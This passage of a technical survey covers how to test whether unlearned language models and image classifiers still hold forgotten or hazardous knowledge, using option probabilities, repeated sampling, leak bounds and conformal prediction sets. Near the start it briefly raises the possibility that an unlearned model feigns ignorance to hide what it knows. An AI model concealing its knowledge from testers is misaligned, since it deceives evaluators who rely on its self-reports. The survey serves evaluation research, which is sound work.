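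*Unlearners Can Lie* found that models treated with RMU or NPO tended not to admit ignorance, even when the prompt strongly reminded them that they could. This is consistent with such a lag, but the tendency was just as strong in the original model, and the study did not ask any model to predict what it would recognise.

Training a model to say it does not know would distort these judgments, as it does other self-reports. The method in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which is for models that handle both images and text, suppresses the target answers and separately trains the model to refuse by imitating a copy prompted to act ignorant. A low judgment might then reflect only the refusal training. A model could also feign ignorance, which a later section discusses.

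Low judgments are weak evidence that unlearning worked. High judgments are more useful, but mainly for choosing which questions to test further. They could come from hidden knowledge, familiarity or a lag in the model's self-assessment. A recognition test can confirm that the model still knows something about the answer. If the model fails that test too, the judgment alone cannot show which explanation is right.

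## Option probabilities and repeated sampling

A tester with access to a model's logits can see how much probability the model gives each option, without asking it to eliminate answers or rate its own knowledge. If the logits aren't available, the tester can ask the same question many times and count the answers. Both methods can reveal knowledge that a single top answer misses, but with either one, the tester can mistake the effects of chance or formatting for knowledge.

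### Probability, rank and margin

A tester can calculate three measures of the correct option from the logits on a four-option question:

- its option probability, calculated with the softmax
- its rank, which is one plus the number of options with a higher logit
- its margin, which is its logit minus the highest logit among the distractors.

The margin is the same whether it is calculated from logits or log-probabilities, because converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same constant from every logit. The table shows the three measures for the four example models.

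| Model | Probability of the right option | Rank | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing | 0.91 | 1 | +3.41 |
| Half-knowing | 0.45 | 2 | −0.04 |
| Ignorant | 0.25 | 2.5 on average | 0 |
| Misinformed | 0.02 | 4 | −3.81 |

The margin hardly separates the model with partial knowledge from the one with none, because it compares the right option with only one distractor and omits the two that the first model has ruled out. It is better at distinguishing a near miss from a strong false belief. The probability of the right option separates all four models, and the logarithmic score described earlier is calculated directly from it.

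The right answer's rank is informative only over many questions, and its average can hide partial knowledge. On four-option questions, a model that ranked the right answer second half the time and third the other half would average 2.5, the same as random ranking. But discarding its first and last choices would always leave two options, one of them right. Testers should therefore report how often each rank occurs.

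*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* studies a model that learned facts about invented people and then unlearned some of them. The researchers ranked the answer options on 120 questions about the forgotten people.

| Rank of the right answer | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 77 | 31 | 11 | 1 |
| After unlearning | 19 | 36 | 36 | 29 |
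| Expected from random ranking | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Unlearning did not move most of the right answers to last place, which would have been a failure because picking the least likely option would then recover them. Always picking the option at the same rank would have been right at most 30% of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing on 120 questions. If the rankings were random, the counts of right answers at each rank would be at least this uneven about 9% of the time. The result is consistent with thorough removal, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate amount of partial knowledge.

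The same study shows why a tester should check whether a model that refuses to answer still has the knowledge. The researchers steered a copy of the original model towards saying "I don't know", without removing any knowledge. The steered copy got none of the questions right in the ordinary format, but it got 45.8% right when it had to choose a letter.

The average margin is harder to interpret, because a negative value can reflect either misinformation or ignorance. An ignorant model with uneven logits will have a negative average margin because the right option has to beat the best of three distractors. With the options rotated through all four positions, the average margin fell from +0.89 to −2.14. If the four logits were drawn independently from the same normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2.5, it would be about −2.1. A tester needs a reference model to know what margin to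 expect from ignorance.

### Letter preference

Option probabilities reflect the option letters as well as the answers. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes a preference for a token, such as "A", from a preference for a position, such as the last option. *GYROval* (2026) cites research from 2024 in which the letters mattered more than position. That research measured how much a model's accuracy varied with the letter of the right answer. Removing the letters and scoring the text of each option reduced the standard deviation from 5.5 to 1.0 for GPT-3.5 on MMLU, and from 28.7 to 13.7 for Falcon-7B-Instruct.

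*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models have less position bias. The small models in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) chose the first letter shown about 95% of the time, whatever the options were.

Even a mild preference for one answer letter can hide partial knowledge. Suppose the partial model in the Kazakhstan question preferred the letter A enough to add one point to the logit of whichever option was listed there. If Almaty were option A, its probability would rise from 0.48 to 0.72 and Astana's would fall from 0.44 to 0.24. A tester would see a probability just below chance for the right answer and might conclude that the model knew nothing about it.

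*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* uses a remedy that needs four passes through each question:

1. Show the question with the options in their original order, and record the log-probability of each letter.
2. Rotate the options and repeat, until every option has appeared once under every letter.
3. Add up the four log-probabilities for each option.

In the example, each city is labeled A exactly once, so each gets the extra point once and the preference cancels out. The cancellation is exact only if the preference adds the same amount to every option.

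Spreading the right answers evenly over the four letters takes less computation and works fairly well for measuring accuracy. In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, a single run with a roughly balanced answer key gave almost the same accuracy as the average over all four positions. But balancing the key does not correct the probabilities on individual questions, so it is not enough for measuring partial knowledge.

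### Spelling, missing letters and temperature

A model can express the same choice with several tokens, such as "A", "a" or "A" with a space before it. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.30 to "A", 0.15 to "a", 0.35 to "B" and 0.05 to "b". The most likely token is "B", but option A has a higher total probability than option B, 0.45 compared with 0.40. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), which includes tests on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, reports many cases in which adding up the probabilities of equivalent tokens changed the top answer.

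An unlearned model may also give almost no probability to any of the four option letters. The option probabilities don't show this, because they depend only on the differences between the letters' logits. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the logits of Llama-3-8B-Instruct after unlearning. NPO lowered the logits of all four letters to similar values, well below those of tokens that led to malformed text. RMU kept the logits closer to the original but changed the order of the options. Small differences between the letters mean less when the model would rarely generate any of them, so testers should also report the letters' total probability.

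Temperature is a setting that makes a model's choices more or less random. The software divides every logit by the temperature, T, before applying the softmax:

p(i) = e^(z(i)/T) / Σ e^(z(j)/T)

The table shows its effect on the partial model, without the letter preference.

| Temperature | Almaty | Astana | Bishkek | Tashkent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
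| 1 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Changing the temperature never changes the order of the options, so the rank is unaffected. As the temperature rises, the probabilities become flatter and the margin shrinks in proportion. Testers should therefore compare probabilities and margins only at the same temperature, normally 1. Unlearning could flatten the probabilities in a similar way by shrinking the differences between logits. The right answer's probability would then fall towards chance while its rank stayed the same, which is a good reason to report both.

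### The likelihood of the full answer text

A tester can avoid letters altogether by hiding the options and scoring the full text of each answer, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their filtered models. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, give the score of an answer a to a question q as

score(a) = (1/|a|) × log P(a | q)

where |a| is the number of tokens in the answer and P(a | q) is the product of their probabilities, each calculated from the question and the tokens before it. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice.

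The formula divides by length because every extra token lowers the product, so a plain likelihood would favour short answers. But this can overcorrect. Suppose "Astana", the correct answer, is a single token with a probability of 0.20, while "Tashkent" is three tokens with probabilities of 0.02, 0.90 and 0.98. The model is about eleven times as likely to write "Astana" (0.20 against 0.018), but the formula ranks "Tashkent" higher, with a per-token average of −1.35 against −1.61. The last two tokens of "Tashkent" are easy to predict after the first, which raises its average.

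The likelihood of one wording of an answer tends to understate what a model knows, because the model may give more probability to another correct wording. Astana's official name was Nur-Sultan from 2019 to 2022, so a model that learned from text of that period might know the right city but give most of the probability to "Nur-Sultan". It might also give more probability to a full sentence than to a single word. The likelihood of a common word or phrase tends to overstate what the model knows, since common wordings are likely even when they are wrong.

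Comparing right and wrong answers written in the same style removes some of this noise. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes such comparisons and notes that a model without the knowledge should, in theory, show a negligible difference between the two. Running the same comparison on a reference model would show how much of the difference comes from style.

Scores based on option letters and scores based on answer text can lead to opposite conclusions. When Feng and colleagues trained unlearned models further, the models regained roughly their original accuracy on WMDP biology questions when scored by letters but not when scored by answer text. The difference was particularly clear for NPO. The letter score may overstate what such a model knows if the extra training mainly restored its ability to handle the test format, while the answer-text score may understate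 it if NPO lowered the likelihood of particular wordings. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting results for several formats side by side.

### Comparison with generated answers

If unlearned models were only withholding their answers, their logits should often favour the right option even when their written answers did not. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) compared eight unlearning methods in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* and found that accuracy calculated from logits mostly agreed with accuracy in the models' outputs. This is good evidence against that simple form of hidden knowledge. However, both measures depend only on the model's first choice, so they could agree even if the right answer was often a close second.

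Models with similar multiple-choice scores can differ much more in their free-text answers. In the study by Fan and colleagues, the NPO and RMU models scored 28% and 27% on multiple-choice WMDP questions, both close to chance. The researchers also had the models answer in their own words, and used a language program to judge whether each response implied the right answer. By this measure, 70% of the original model's responses did, compared with 16% of the RMU model's and 2% of the NPO model's.

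The lower figure does not show that NPO removed more knowledge, because a model that can no longer write coherent sentences will fail an open-ended test even if it retains the knowledge. The NPO model often produced malformed text, and it scored 46% on MMLU, compared with 60% for the RMU model.

Likelihood can also rise while performance falls. *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026) tested unlearning on problems that require a worked solution. In one setting, the average log-probability of the solution tokens fell by 0.143, while that of the final-answer tokens rose by 0.975, making each answer token about 2.7 times as likely on average. In a milder setting, the researchers looked at eight problems that the model had solved before unlearning but got wrong afterwards, and the likelihood of the final answer had not fallen on any of them. A high likelihood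 for the answer is therefore a sign that some knowledge remains, but it does not mean that the model can reach the answer unaided.

### What repeated sampling can rule out

Commercial services rarely expose option probabilities, as *GYROval* notes, so outside testers often have only the text a model writes. Many evaluations collect one response to each question using greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely next token. The partial model would answer "Almaty" every time. In ordinary use, software usually picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same model would often answer "Astana".

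If each response has a probability p of containing the right answer, and the responses are independent, the probability that at least one of k responses contains it is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A probability that looks negligible for one response can matter a great deal when someone asks repeatedly. If the probability p of getting the answer in one response is 2%, the chance of missing it 64 times in a row is 0.98^64, or 27%, so the answer appears at least once 73% of the time.

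Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, used a standard statistical method to limit how large p could be. The tester samples n responses and counts the number of leaks, S, meaning responses that contain the forgotten information. The binary leakage bound is

M = B(1 − α; S + 1, n − S)

where B is a quantile of the beta distribution and α is the accepted risk of error, such as 5%. In plain terms, M is the highest leak rate at which a count as low as S would still have a probability of α. If the true rate is p, the calculated bound will be at least p in 95% or more of such tests.

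When there are no leaks, the upper bound simplifies to 1 − α^(1/n), which is 2.95% for 100 samples and α = 0.05. A model that never leaked in 100 samples could still leak in nearly 3% of responses. At that rate, the chance of at least one leak in 128 responses would be 98%. Two leaks in 100 samples would raise the bound to 6.2%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 samples per question, all without a leak. Sampling also cannot find answers that a model stores but never generates.

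Scholten and colleagues applied the bound to a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They counted a response as a leak if it contained a relevant keyword. Greedy decoding suggested that the knowledge was gone, but the upper bound on the leak rate was above 10% for 38% of the questions. The actual leak rates were probably somewhat lower, since these are upper bounds and a keyword can sometimes appear by chance.

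A second bound handles responses that are partly right, which a tester scores from 0 to 1. It limits the probability that a response scores above any chosen level x:

M(x) = (share of samples scoring above x) + √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

This bound is more flexible but less precise than the binary bound. With 1,024 samples and no response above the chosen level, it gives 3.8% rather than 0.3%.

All these guarantees apply to one fixed prompt and one set of sampling settings. They do not cover a reworded question.

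### The leak@k metric

Reisizadeh and colleagues built on this work by measuring how leakage grows with the number of attempts. Their leak@k is the expected score of the most revealing response among k samples:

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)]

where each S is a score from 0 (no leak) to 1 (a full leak). If every response scores either 0 or 1, leak@k on a single question is the same as 1 − (1 − p)^k.

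The tester could estimate it by drawing k responses and taking the highest score, but one such draw is very noisy. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead draw a larger number, n, and calculate the average result over every possible group of k responses. If c of the n responses leak, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of groups that contain no leak. With 4 leaks in 200 responses and k = 64, the estimate is 79%. Putting the observed rate of 2% straight into the earlier formula would give 73%. That shortcut is too low on average, because chance variation in the observed rate lowers the result more than it raises it. The estimate from groups has no such bias.

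For scores between 0 and 1, the researchers sort the responses from lowest to highest and use

leak@k = Σ (s_j − s_(j−1)) × (1 − C(j − 1, k) / C(n, k))

where s_j is the j-th lowest score and s_0 is zero. Suppose that three responses score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, and k is 2. The three possible pairs have top scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, which average 0.6, and the formula gives the same result.

### Results on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP

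TOFU is a set of questions about 200 invented authors. Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled 200 responses per question from small models that were supposed to have forgotten 20 of these authors. They counted a response as a leak if a language model judged that it implied the right answer. They compared these models with a reference model trained without any information about those 20 authors.

| Model | leak@1 | leak@16 | leak@128 |
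|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| Reference | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

The reference model scored 0.622 on facts it had never seen, which weakens the evidence for the researchers' conclusion that nearly all existing methods fail to make models forget. Lucky guesses, clues in the questions and mistakes by the judging program could all have contributed to that score. The NPO model's 0.745 is only 0.123 higher, which suggests some residual knowledge, but much less than the raw score does.

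BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO, scored far below the reference model. So did RULE-GradDiff, the researchers' own method, which repeatedly samples the model and trains it against the leaks it finds. Scores this low, like Coombs scores well below zero, are a sign of suppression and do not show that the knowledge is gone.

Leakage also varied a great deal between questions. If the NPO model had leaked at its average rate of 20.6% on every question, leak@16 would have been 97%, but it was 56%. Putting an average rate into the formula for repeated attempts can therefore overestimate the chance of at least one leak.

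The NPO model's average leak rate was almost the same with greedy decoding (19.0% of questions) as with sampling (20.5% of responses), but the results for individual questions changed. Questions that had not leaked under greedy decoding leaked in 10.7% of samples, while those that had leaked did so again in only 62.4%.

MUSE-News has 100 questions about BBC news stories. The score was the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the response. NPO's score rose from 0.23 with one sample to 0.94 with 128, and BLUR-NPO's rose from 0.12 to 0.79. The same caution applies to these figures. When asked how much data a group of hackers had stolen, even a model retrained without the stories gave the right figure, 100 gigabytes, in at least one of 128 samples.

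The sampling settings had a large effect on leakage. Top-p limits the model to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. On TOFU, leakage hardly grew with more samples when top-p was 0.2, even at a temperature of 1, but it clearly grew when top-p was 1, even at a temperature of 0.2.

In the partial model, "Almaty" alone has a probability above 0.2, so the model can never choose "Astana" at a top-p of 0.2. With top-p at 1 and a temperature of 0.2, "Astana" still has a probability of 0.38 because its logit is so close to that of "Almaty". Low temperatures suppress options with much lower logits but preserve near ties, and partial knowledge often appears as a near tie.

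On the WMDP biology questions, the share that an RMU model answered correctly at least once rose with the number of samples. For an NPO model, the share stayed at 26% however many samples the researchers took. They describe the rise as leakage and the flat result as a sign that NPO had disrupted the model's ability to choose an answer. When the models answered in free text, an AI judge found more leakage from RMU when sampling was more random, while the NPO model wrote gibberish.

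### Why repeated picks overstate knowledge

The free-text result is better evidence about RMU than the multiple-choice result. A model that keeps guessing on a four-option question will soon pick the right option, so its score should rise with repeated sampling even if it has no knowledge. The table shows the chance that each example model picks the right option at least once.

| Model | 1 sample | 4 samples | 16 samples | 64 samples |
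|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing | 91% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Half-knowing | 45% | 91% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Ignorant | 25% | 68% | 99% | over 99% |
| Misinformed | 2% | 8% | 28% | 73% |

After 16 samples, the model without the knowledge scores almost as high as the model that has it. A model that always chose the letter D would stay near 25% however many samples were drawn, as the NPO model did. On this kind of multiple-choice test, leak@k mostly measures how random a model's choices are.

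A tester should ask the model the same question many times, with temperature and top-p both set to 1, and count how often it picks each option. These shares estimate the option probabilities, which the tester can use to calculate ranks, Coombs scores and information over chance. If a model with partial knowledge gives the right one of four options a 45% probability, 100 samples would estimate that probability to within about 10 points. That is enough to show, even on a single question, that it is clearly above the 25% expected by chance.

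Open-ended questions have no fixed chance level, because the odds of a lucky guess depend on how many answers seem plausible. A model that knew only that the capital of Kazakhstan was a large Central Asian city might name Astana within a few dozen attempts. The best available baseline is a reference model's score on the same questions, with the same settings and number of samples.

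## Conformal prediction sets

An elimination test needs a rule for when an option is unlikely enough to discard. Conformal prediction derives that rule from data. The tester asks the model questions with known answers and records the probability it assigns to each right answer. They use these probabilities to set a cut-off that the right answer should clear at a chosen rate, such as 90%. On a new question, the options that clear the cut-off form the prediction set.

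### Setting the cut-off

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. On a multiple-choice test, it works as follows:

1. Set aside n calibration questions that the model did not see in training.
2. Score each one as one minus the option probability of the right answer. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
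3. Choose an error rate, α, such as 0.10 for 90% coverage. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This score is the threshold.
4. On each new question, keep every option for which one minus its probability is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose a tester has 19 calibration questions, and the model gives the right answers these probabilities:

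0.97, 0.95, 0.94, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.81, 0.77, 0.72, 0.66, 0.60, 0.53, 0.45, 0.38, 0.30, 0.21, 0.10, 0.04

For 90% coverage, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18. The 18th-lowest score comes from the second-lowest probability, 0.10, so the threshold is 0.90. The tester therefore keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.10. If the four example models all had this cut-off, their sets would be:

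| Model | A (correct) | B | C | D | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | {A} |
| Half-knowing | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.04 | {A, B} |
| Ignorant | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | {A, B, C, D} |
| Misinformed | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.04 | {B} |

The half-knowing and misinformed models have sets of different sizes, and only the half-knowing model's set contains the right answer.

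### What the guarantee promises

The guarantee relies on exchangeability, which means the new question could just as well have been one of the calibration questions. If so, when the tester ranks the score of its right answer with the other 19 scores, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. The right answer stays in the set if its score takes one of the first 18 places, which happens 90% of the time. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate.

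The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new questions. With only 19 calibration questions, about one selection in twenty would set the cut-off so high that true coverage falls below 77%. With 500 calibration questions, about one selection in twenty would give a true coverage below about 88%.

The guarantee also doesn't apply to each kind of question separately. Angelopoulos and Bates note that this version tends to cover hard groups of questions too rarely and easy ones too often. A model's prediction sets could contain the right answer for 90% of a whole exam while nearly always excluding it on a small hazardous part.

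The model's knowledge affects how small the prediction sets can be, but coverage does not measure that knowledge. Even if the scores were random noise, the method would still reach 90% coverage by making the sets large enough.

In *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) applied conformal prediction to LLaMA-13B on 16 MMLU subjects. They averaged each option's probability over ten prompts, used half of each subject's questions for calibration and repeated the random split 100 times. Coverage was close to the 90% target in every subject. Prediction sets were largest in difficult subjects such as formal logic and smallest in easier ones such as marketing. Within every subject, the model's top answer was right less often on questions with larger sets.

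### Elimination with a calibrated cut-off

A conformal set contains the options left after elimination, as in Coombs's format, but the cut-off is different. Coombs's rule always sets it at 25% on a four-option question, while the conformal cut-off depends on how the model did on the calibration questions. In the worked example, an option with a probability of 0.20 would stay in the set because this model sometimes gives right answers probabilities that low.

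Vishwakarma, Mishler and colleagues (2025) also make the comparison with exam technique in *Prune 'n Predict*. They removed the options outside the conformal set, relabeled the rest and asked the model again. This improved accuracy on MMLU and two other benchmarks. The second answer can be better only if the model's first probabilities contained useful information that its first answer did not use, so the gain is evidence of partial knowledge in ordinary models. They also warn that sets based on logits are often large, and they trained a separate scoring function to make them smaller.

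### Which questions to calibrate on

A tester checking an unlearned model can take the calibration questions from a subject the model was meant to keep or from the one it was meant to forget. This choice changes what the tester can learn from the sets. The next table assumes that every question on the forgotten subject produces the same probabilities as the example.

| Model | Set with a cut-off of 0.10 from a retained subject | Set after calibration on the forgotten subject |
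|---|---|---|
| Knowing | {A} | {A} |
| Half-knowing | {A, B} | {A, B} |
| Ignorant | {A, B, C, D} | {A, B, C, D} |
| Misinformed | {B} | {A, B, C, D} |

The misinformed model gives the right answer a probability of only 0.02. Calibrating on the forgotten subject lowers the cut-off to 0.02, which every option meets, so a full set can come from confident errors as well as ignorance. Coverage is close to the target for any model calibrated this way, so only set size is informative.

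Calibrating on a retained subject still distinguishes the misinformed model, but the coverage guarantee no longer applies because the two subjects are not exchangeable. Coverage could fall just because hazardous questions are harder. When Kumar and colleagues calibrated on high-school computer science and tested on business ethics, coverage fell to about 83%. It changed less between similar subjects, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge. A tester could look for a similar harmless subject and also run the original model, to measure how much coverage it loses from the same change of subject.

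### Fake forgetting in image classifiers

The most direct use of conformal sets to check unlearning comes from image classification. In *Tackling Fake Forgetting through Uncertainty Quantification*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can misclassify an image after unlearning without having forgotten it. They call this "fake forgetting" when the true label is still in the conformal set.

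Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. They tried to make the model forget a random 10% or 50% of its training images by retraining it from scratch without them, finetuning the original model on the remaining images, or training the original model on the forget images with random labels. They then built 95% prediction sets using 2,000 calibration images and counted how many of the misclassified forget images still had their true label in the set.

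| Method | Images to forget | Misclassified | True label still in the set | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 10% | 431 | 132 | 30.6% |
| Finetuning | 10% | 192 | 112 | 58.3% |
| Random labels | 10% | 380 | 173 | 45.5% |
| Retraining | 50% | 2,745 | 1,573 | 57.3% |
| Finetuning | 50% | 647 | 431 | 66.6% |
| Random labels | 50% | 2,625 | 1,795 | 68.4% |

Shi and colleagues report that the sets recovered an average of 54.6% of the misclassified images. They conclude that accuracy on the forget images is an unreliable measure of forgetting.

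That conclusion is sound, but the 54.6% average includes the retrained models, so it is not the share of apparent forgetting that was fake. The retrained models never saw the forget images and so could not have retained anything specific to them. They learned to recognize trucks, for example, from other pictures of trucks. Shi and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim the retrained model shows fake forgetting.

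The retrained models' shares follow almost entirely from their accuracy and coverage. If every correctly classified image has its true label in the set, then

share of mistakes recovered = (coverage − accuracy) / (1 − accuracy)

The model retrained without 10% of the images classified 91.4% of them correctly, and its sets covered 94.1%. The formula gives 32%, close to the observed 30.6%. The model retrained without half of the images had an accuracy of 89.0% and a coverage of 95.5%, for which the formula gives 59%, against an observed 57.3%. The second model had less training data and made more mistakes, so its sets had to recover more of them to reach the 95% target.

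The retrained model in the same setting is therefore the useful baseline. The share after finetuning was 28 percentage points above this baseline when the researchers removed 10% of the images, but only 9 points above it when they removed half. With random labels, the differences were 15 and 11 points. These differences suggest that the models retained some knowledge, especially after finetuning, but much less than the raw shares suggest.

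A low share can also be misleading. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on the forget images, had a share of only 6.7% in the 10% setting, because the sets recovered two of the 30 forget images that the model misclassified. But the model still classified more than 99% of the 5,000 forget images correctly, so it had forgotten almost nothing.

### The conformal ratio

Shi and colleagues propose a measure that includes every forget image and takes set size into account:

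conformal ratio = coverage / average set size

A lower ratio on the forget images is supposed to mean stronger forgetting. If every question on a test matched the first table in this section, the knowing model would have a ratio of 1, the half-knowing model 0.5, the ignorant model 0.25 and the misinformed model 0.

A set of k options chosen without any knowledge contains the correct answer to a four-option question with probability k/4. The chance level for the ratio of coverage to average set size is therefore 0.25, however large the sets are. A ratio clearly above 0.25 is evidence of knowledge about the answers, or of cues in their wording. A ratio clearly below 0.25 may be a trace of the original knowledge, as may a Coombs score well below zero.

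The results for removing 10% of the CIFAR-10 images show how the ratio works. The last column gives the ratio on ordinary test images, which none of the models was trained on.

| Method | Coverage of forget images | Average set size | Ratio on forget images | Ratio on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.941 | 1.089 | 0.864 | 0.879 |
| Finetuning | 0.994 | 1.008 | 0.986 | 0.927 |
| Random labels | 0.970 | 1.242 | 0.788 | 0.796 |

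The retrained model had nearly the same ratio on the forget images and new ones, because both were new to it. Training on random labels lowered both ratios, so that model's low ratio on the forget images mostly reflects a general loss of certainty. Only the finetuned model did clearly better on the forget images than on new ones, which suggests that it still remembered them. However, its coverage of 99.4% implies that about 30 true labels were missing from the sets, while the counts in the earlier table imply at least 80. The figures may come from different runs.

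Because the ratio is an average, it can also be the same for different kinds of knowledge. A model that knew half the answers and was misinformed about the rest would have 50% coverage and one option in every set, giving it a ratio of 0.5, the same as the half-knowing model. Reporting coverage separately for each set size would distinguish the two, because the partly misinformed model would have only one-option sets and the half-knowing model only two-option sets.

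Shi and colleagues also built an unlearning method that adds a penalty during training until the true label's score passes the threshold, which pushes that label out of the set. The method lowered the conformal ratio with only a small loss of accuracy on test images. However, once a developer has trained a model to exclude the true label, the label's absence from the set is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, and a different measurement would have to confirm it.

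### When the sets include every option

A model can have high coverage for a class it has completely forgotten. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues retrained the classifier without any images from one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The retrained model never identified that class correctly, yet its sets for those images had 100% coverage because they included all ten labels. The cut-off for that class had fallen almost to zero, as it did for the misinformed model above. The ratio was 0.10, which is the chance level for ten labels. A similar test with 20 labels gave sets containing all 20 and a ratio of 0.05.

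On a four-option test, prediction sets easily reach this limit. A model with no knowledge needs an average of at least 3.6 options per set to reach 90% coverage. Average set size therefore differs by fewer than three options between no knowledge and full knowledge, and partial knowledge can go undetected within that range.

Suppose a model half-knows 85% of the answers and is misinformed about the other 15%, with the probabilities in the example. If the tester calibrates on the same subject at 90% coverage, the cut-off must be low enough to include the correct answers to some of the misinformed questions, which have a probability of 0.02. The prediction set then contains all four options on every question, and the ratio is 0.25, the same as for ignorance. At 80% coverage, the cut-off rises to 0.45. The set is then {A, B} for the half-known questions and {B} for the misinformed ones, and the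 ratio is 0.46.

Testers should try several coverage levels. Shi and colleagues recommend a high level for their image classifiers because those models were so accurate that an 80% target produced many empty sets. Unlearned language models that score near chance produce overly large sets instead, so lower targets are likely to be more informative for them.

When neither the sets nor the cut-off hits such a limit, the method can distinguish between models with the same accuracy. For example, the two earlier models with 33% accuracy have different average set sizes after calibration on the same subject at 90% coverage. The model that can always rule out one distractor has sets of three options. The model that knows one answer in nine has sets of one option on the questions it knows and four on the rest, an average of 3.67. Their ratios are 0.33 and 0.27, respectively.

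### Broken exchangeability

Unlearning breaks the assumption behind the guarantee. Training treats the forget data differently from the calibration data, so a new forget example is no longer interchangeable with a calibration example. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and say they are borrowing the concept of conformal prediction to evaluate unlearning. Their sets can still be useful as a measurement, but 95% coverage is not guaranteed for the forget images.

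After unlearning with random labels, one of the researchers' models gave forget images a very different spread of scores from calibration images. To reduce this mismatch, they trained a "shadow" model that learned the calibration images and then unlearned them with random labels in the same way. This brought the two distributions much closer together but required training another model. A version that started from the existing model took less compute but helped less.

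### Conformal unlearning

Alkhatib, Jamal and Tay (2025) use coverage to define successful unlearning in *Conformal Unlearning*. The prediction sets must contain the right answer for at least a fraction 1 − α of the retained data and miss it for at least a fraction β of the forgotten data. Because a set containing every possible label is uninformative, they also propose counting only sets below a chosen size. With 20 document categories, for example, they suggest that a set of ten that includes a confidential label may be too broad to count as a leak, while a set of five would be informative.

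The definition has a built-in limit when the calibration data contain the same mix of retained and forgotten material as the test. The sets can miss at most a share α of all the answers, so if forgotten questions make up a share f of the test, then

β ≤ α / f

If the prediction sets contain the correct answer for 95% of questions, and 5% of the questions are about the forgotten subject, the sets could in principle miss every answer on that subject. If half of the questions were about the forgotten subject, the sets could miss at most 10% of those answers, however thorough the unlearning was.

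Alkhatib and colleagues reject the retrained model as a standard. They grouped the images in a 100-class collection by visual similarity and retrained a classifier without five of the groups. It correctly classified only 35% of unseen images from those groups, but its prediction sets contained the true label for 91% of them. They call this "fake conformal unlearning" and say that such a model retains substantial knowledge of the forgotten data.

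Whether that label is fair depends on the purpose of the test. The retrained model could only have learned to recognise these images from similar ones that remained in the training data, so strictly speaking it had no residual knowledge. But someone worried about misuse may care more about what a model can answer than where it learned it, and for them high coverage with small sets is a warning whatever its source.

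A high target for missed answers creates a different problem on multiple-choice tests, because a misinformed model meets the target best. Its sets reliably exclude the right answer, while one-option sets chosen at random from four options would miss it only 75% of the time.

The framework paper also criticises the conformal ratio for becoming very small when there are many labels. In one of its tests with 100 labels, Shi and colleagues' method had a ratio of 0.04 on retained images, even though the sets covered 96% of them, and 0.02 on forgotten images. The ratio is easier to interpret when compared with chance, which is 0.01 with 100 labels. The model was at about four times chance on the retained images and twice chance on the forgotten ones.

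### Conformal measures for language models

Nearly all of this unlearning evidence comes from image classifiers. Alkhatib and colleagues included one text dataset, but the task was to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics. An image classifier has a fixed list of labels and many training examples of each. On a hazardous-knowledge test, the answer options change with every question, and the relevant fact may have appeared only a few times in the model's training data. A language model's option probabilities also depend on the prompt wording and on any preference for certain answer letters. The results show that a model can retain considerable knowledge even when its top answer is wrong, but not how often this happens in unlearned language models.

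No published study appears to have used conformal sets to measure what an unlearned language model still knows, although the necessary methods exist. *Length Optimization in Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses Llama 2 on five sets of multiple-choice questions and scores each option as one minus its probability. For models without accessible logits, *Conformal P-Value in Multiple-Choice Question Answering Tasks with Provable Risk Control* (2025) replaces the probability with the share of sampled responses that choose each option. *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023) builds sets of free-text answers by sampling answers, rejecting some and using a calibrated rule to decide when to stop. Free-text sets have no simple chance level, so their size would be harder to interpret.

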